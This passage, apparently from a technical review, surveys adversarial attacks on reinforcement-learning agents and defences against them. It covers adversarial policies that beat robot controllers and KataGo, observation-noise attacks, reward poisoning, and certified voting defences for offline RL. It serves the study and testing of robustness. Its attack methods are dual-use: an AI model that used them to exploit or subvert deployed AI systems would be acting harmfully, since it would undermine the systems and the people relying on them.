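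The experiments trained a two-player version of DDPG on eight simulated robots, with $\delta = 0.1$, half a million time steps and five seeds, and then changed the robots' mass and friction. The noisy method outperformed two forms of gradient play and succeeded on an inverted pendulum where an earlier robust method had failed.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from solving the game better. The noisy method was tuned over 24 combinations of exploration settings, and the baselines over six. Noise also helped when there was no adversary. A single learner trained with noisy updates on the ordinary objective did about as well as gradient play on the robust objective, or better.

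### An equilibrium when only the rewards are under attack

For an adversary who can change nothing but the rewards, an equilibrium does exist. Zeng and colleagues proved that if the adversary chooses the rewards $r$ from a closed, bounded and convex set, then

$$\max_\pi \min_r J(\pi,r) = \min_r \max_\pi J(\pi,r).$$

On the left, the learner commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst rewards for it. On the right, the adversary commits first. The two sides are equal here, so the learner loses nothing by moving first. In the game with $(\theta-\omega)^2$, the two sides are 0 and 1.

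The proof requires the return to be convex in the rewards, which holds because the return is linear in them. It also requires a slightly stronger form of connectedness between good policies, in which a single path between two policies works for every choice of rewards. Such a path exists because it depends only on how often each policy visits each state. The theorem covers tabular policies and the extremely wide networks mentioned earlier, in tasks where every policy keeps returning to every state. It does not cover an adversary who alters transitions or observations, because the return may not be convex in those.

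The theorem does not come with an algorithm, and gradient play can miss the equilibrium it promises. Suppose there is one state, and the adversary divides a reward of 1 between two actions, giving $x$ to the first and $1-x$ to the second. If the learner takes the first action with probability $p$, its return is

$$J = px + (1-p)(1-x).$$

At the equilibrium, the learner's $p$ and the adversary's $x$ are both 0.5, and so is the return. The slope of the return is $2x-1$ with respect to $p$ and $2p-1$ with respect to $x$. If they start at $p=0.5$ and $x=0.75$, the learner moves toward the action with the higher reward, the adversary moves the reward away from it, and they circle the equilibrium forever. Averaging $p$ and $x$ over a full cycle gives the equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed when the learner and adversary are neural networks and the average is taken over their weights.

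In a small tabular problem, the learner's policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. The return is linear in those frequencies, so standard convex optimisation finds the equilibrium. For large problems, designers are left with gradient play, which isn't guaranteed to find it.

### What a failed attack proves

Designers have to test a robustly trained policy by freezing it and training an adversarial policy against it. The damage this attacker does is a lower bound on the damage the best possible attacker could do. A successful attack proves that the policy is weak, but an attack may fail only because the attacker's training got stuck or ended too soon.

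In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against each other. They trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and kept the best of five seeds. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, but an attacker playing as the blocker won 86% without ever standing up, because its contorted position on the ground confused the runner. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games.

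Their sumo results show how loose such a lower bound can be. Against two of the three humanoid victims, the trained attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than existing opponents had won, so training had failed to find better strategies that were available. A local optimum could explain this, but so could the attackers' much shorter training.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend the runner by training it further against its attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner lost its ability to beat an ordinary blocker. Training it against both kinds of opponent reduced this problem but did not remove it. The researchers then trained new attackers against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had, this time by tripping the runner up. They think the new attackers benefit from starting at random. Two policies trained together may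 settle into an equilibrium that holds only against small changes, and a new attacker probably starts outside its basin.

### The strongest attack can look like help

Some testers save effort by using a simple rule instead of a trained attacker. For attacks that add faint noise to the victim's observations, a popular rule is to make the victim's best action less likely at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, proved that this rule can miss the worst attack in a task with only two decisions.

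In a numerical example of the task, the victim can stop in the first state and collect a reward of 7, or continue to a second state, where one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives -10. The victim continues with probability 0.7. In the second state it picks the good action with probability 0.9, so the expected reward for continuing is 8, compared with 7 for stopping. The attacker can shift each probability by up to 0.3.

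| Attack | Chance of continuing | Chance of the good action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Make the best action less likely each time | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Strongest attack | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Once the attacker has interfered in the second state, continuing is worth only 2. The strongest attack therefore encourages the victim to continue, which was its best action before the attack. An attacker that follows the gradient discourages continuing at first, then switches to encouraging it when the value of the second state drops below 7.

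Trained attackers can also fail. Sun and colleagues compared their attack method, PA-AD, with an older one, SA-RL. SA-RL trains a network to choose the noise directly. In PA-AD, a trained "director" chooses how the victim's behaviour should change, and a separate calculation finds the noise that achieves it. Both were allowed the same amount of noise, but PA-AD also uses the gradients of the victim's network. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for policies trained in alternation with one of the two attackers.

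| Simulated robot | Trained against | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | SA-RL | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-AD | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| Walker | SA-RL | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker | PA-AD | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Hopper | SA-RL | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-AD | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

The first Ant policy kept 70% of its return under SA-RL, the attack it had trained against, but 4% under the other attack. Someone who had tested it only with SA-RL would have thought it fairly robust.

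On the Hopper policy in the last row, the older attack did more damage than PA-AD. With perfect optimisation, either method would find the strongest possible attack, as Sun and colleagues show for tasks with finitely many states. PA-AD seems to have stopped about 1,000 points short there. Sun and colleagues also say that deep reinforcement learning usually fails to find the global optimum in large tasks.

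### Go programs that lost again

An attacker can be trained to beat one of the best Go programs, even though these programs play far better than any human and the attacker can only make legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained two attackers against KataGo, the strongest open-source program. Amateurs can easily beat both attackers. The first tricked KataGo into passing too early, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a second attacker, which lured the defended program into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 of its games when the program did not look ahead, and 95.7% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move.

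An attacker that starts with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong program, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their attacker against weaker, earlier versions of KataGo first, then against stronger versions with more search as the attacker improved. Without this step, a tester might have concluded that KataGo was safe.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new attackers beat all of them. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board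 differently. The table gives results for the first two defences and for the earlier rule against passing. Most attacks weaken as the victim examines more positions, and KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 positions.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
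| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, and the last attacker in the series used 26%. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People easily recognise the variations, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

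During the nine rounds, the defenders from rounds five, six and eight looked unusually robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The attacker from round nine then beat every defender in the series, even with deep search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three defenders were no stronger than the rest and that their attackers had been stuck in local minima. The earlier attackers certainly missed a winning strategy, but it is less clear that a local optimum was to blame, since each attacker had a limit on computing power and the ninth trained for longer than the others.

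### What a test should report

The strength of a robustness claim depends on how thoroughly attacks were searched for, so a report should describe the search in some detail, starting with the number of restarts. If one training run in five finds a victim's weakness, it takes 14 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The restarts should also begin from different attackers. Tseng and colleagues found a new kind of attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, by starting from an early, less specialised attacker.

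The best attacker gives the tightest lower bound on how exploitable the victim is, but the spread across seeds is also worth publishing because it indicates how easily someone else would find such an attacker. When the best of many attackers is selected, its win rate will be partly due to luck, so it should be measured again on fresh games before it is quoted. Gleave and colleagues plot the median, minimum and maximum over five seeds, which is good practice, although five is not many.

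Readers also need to know how much computing power the attacker had relative to the victim, how large its changes could be, and whether it had access to the internals of the victim's network. Learning curves help too, because they show whether the attacker was still improving when training stopped, in which case it had not reached its limit. At least one attacker should use a method that played no part in training the defence. The Ant policy whose score fell from 3,765 to 220 would have failed that test.

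### Planning for every reward the attacker could have hidden

Some defences have guarantees that do not depend on the result of a search. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) consider a learner that receives a complete set of poisoned rewards and suspects the poisoning. They assume that the attacker made the target policy best by a certain margin while minimising the sum of squared changes to the rewards. Such an attack leaves evidence, because every alternative policy the attacker had to make worse ends up exactly that margin below the target.

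Take a single choice between three actions, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0. To make B best by 0.1, the cheapest attack lowers A to 0.55 and raises B to 0.65. The learner sees 0.55, 0.65 and 0. If it knows that attackers use a margin of 0.1, it can infer that the true rewards were $0.55+\alpha$, $0.65-\alpha$ and 0, for some $\alpha \ge 0$ that it cannot determine. A policy that chooses A and B with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ then really earns

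$$0.55\,p_A + 0.65\,p_B + \alpha\,(p_A - p_B).$$

If $p_B$ is larger than $p_A$, this can be arbitrarily bad. Choosing A and B half the time each gives the best worst case, earning 0.6 whatever $\alpha$ is. A policy fooled by the attack would have earned 0.2. The minimax equality also holds here, because the least favourable plausible rewards give A and B 0.6 each, and no policy can earn more than 0.6 from them.

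In a larger MDP, the learner chooses the share of discounted time $\psi(s,a)$ that it will spend on each action in each state, and solves

$$\max_\psi \,\langle \psi, \hat R\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle \psi^{s,a} - \psi^\dagger,\, \psi\rangle \ge 0.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the poisoned reward function, $\psi^\dagger$ describes the target policy, and $\psi^{s,a}$ describes the policy that differs from it only by taking action $a$ in state $s$. There is one constraint for each such policy that falls short of the target by exactly the margin. The problem is linear, so any local optimum is also a global one. The resulting policy's true return is at least as high as the return the learner calculates from the poisoned rewards. On a four-state chain, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence's policy scored 0.03, and the best policy scored 0.34.

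The learner needs only an upper limit on the margin, not its exact value, but a wrong limit reduces its return. If the limit is too low, the defence detects no attack and adopts the target policy, which has a return of 0.2 in the example. If the rewards were never altered, using the defence reduces the return from 0.65 to 0.6. An attacker who knows the defender's limit can exceed it by making larger changes to the rewards.

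Banihashem and colleagues also assume a small tabular problem with known transitions, in which every policy reaches every state. Random noise added after the attack weakens the defence because the margins no longer match exactly. An attacker might add uneven changes on purpose. In some problems the defence can do worse than the target policy. The defence's lower bound on the true return still holds in those cases, but it may be low.

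### Certificates for policies trained on poisoned data

A certificate for offline reinforcement learning is a proof that tampering with a limited part of the stored data could not have changed what the policy does, or could not have pushed its return below a certain level. Voting is the simplest way to get one. Suppose a developer divides the recorded episodes into 50 groups, trains a separate policy on each group, and lets the 50 policies vote on every action. In some state, 35 vote for left and 15 for right, a lead of 20. Altering one episode affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote and narrows the lead by at most two. An attacker who altered nine episodes could therefore have narrowed the lead by at most 18, and the vote would still have gone to left.

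The argument is based on a count of the policies that the attack could affect. It holds wherever those policies end up, whether at a global optimum, a local optimum or neither, so it doesn't require predicting how poisoned training turns out. It does require the other policies to come out the same with or without the attack, so the developer has to fix the seeds and use deterministic computation.

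Turning this into a bound on total reward is harder, because one changed action leads to different states and different votes. *COPA* (2022) describes itself as the first work to certify general offline reinforcement learning against poisoning. Earlier guarantees relied on linear MDPs. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides certified radii, which measure how much tampering a policy can withstand, and lower bounds on cumulative reward. It covers attackers who corrupt whole episodes during data collection and attackers who alter individual steps afterwards. The 2026 test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues offers a different kind of assurance, since it concerns only one target policy.

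Voting requires the developer to train and run 50 policies, each on a fiftieth of the data, which may be too little for a difficult task. Using more groups allows the certificate to cover more alterations but makes each voter weaker. The certificate does not cover tampering beyond its limit, and a policy can be stable and still perform badly.

Certificates give a lower bound on how much an attacker must alter, and successful attacks give an upper bound, so a thorough evaluation would include both. If a certificate shows that altering nine episodes cannot change an action, and the best known attack alters forty, the smallest number that works is between ten and forty.
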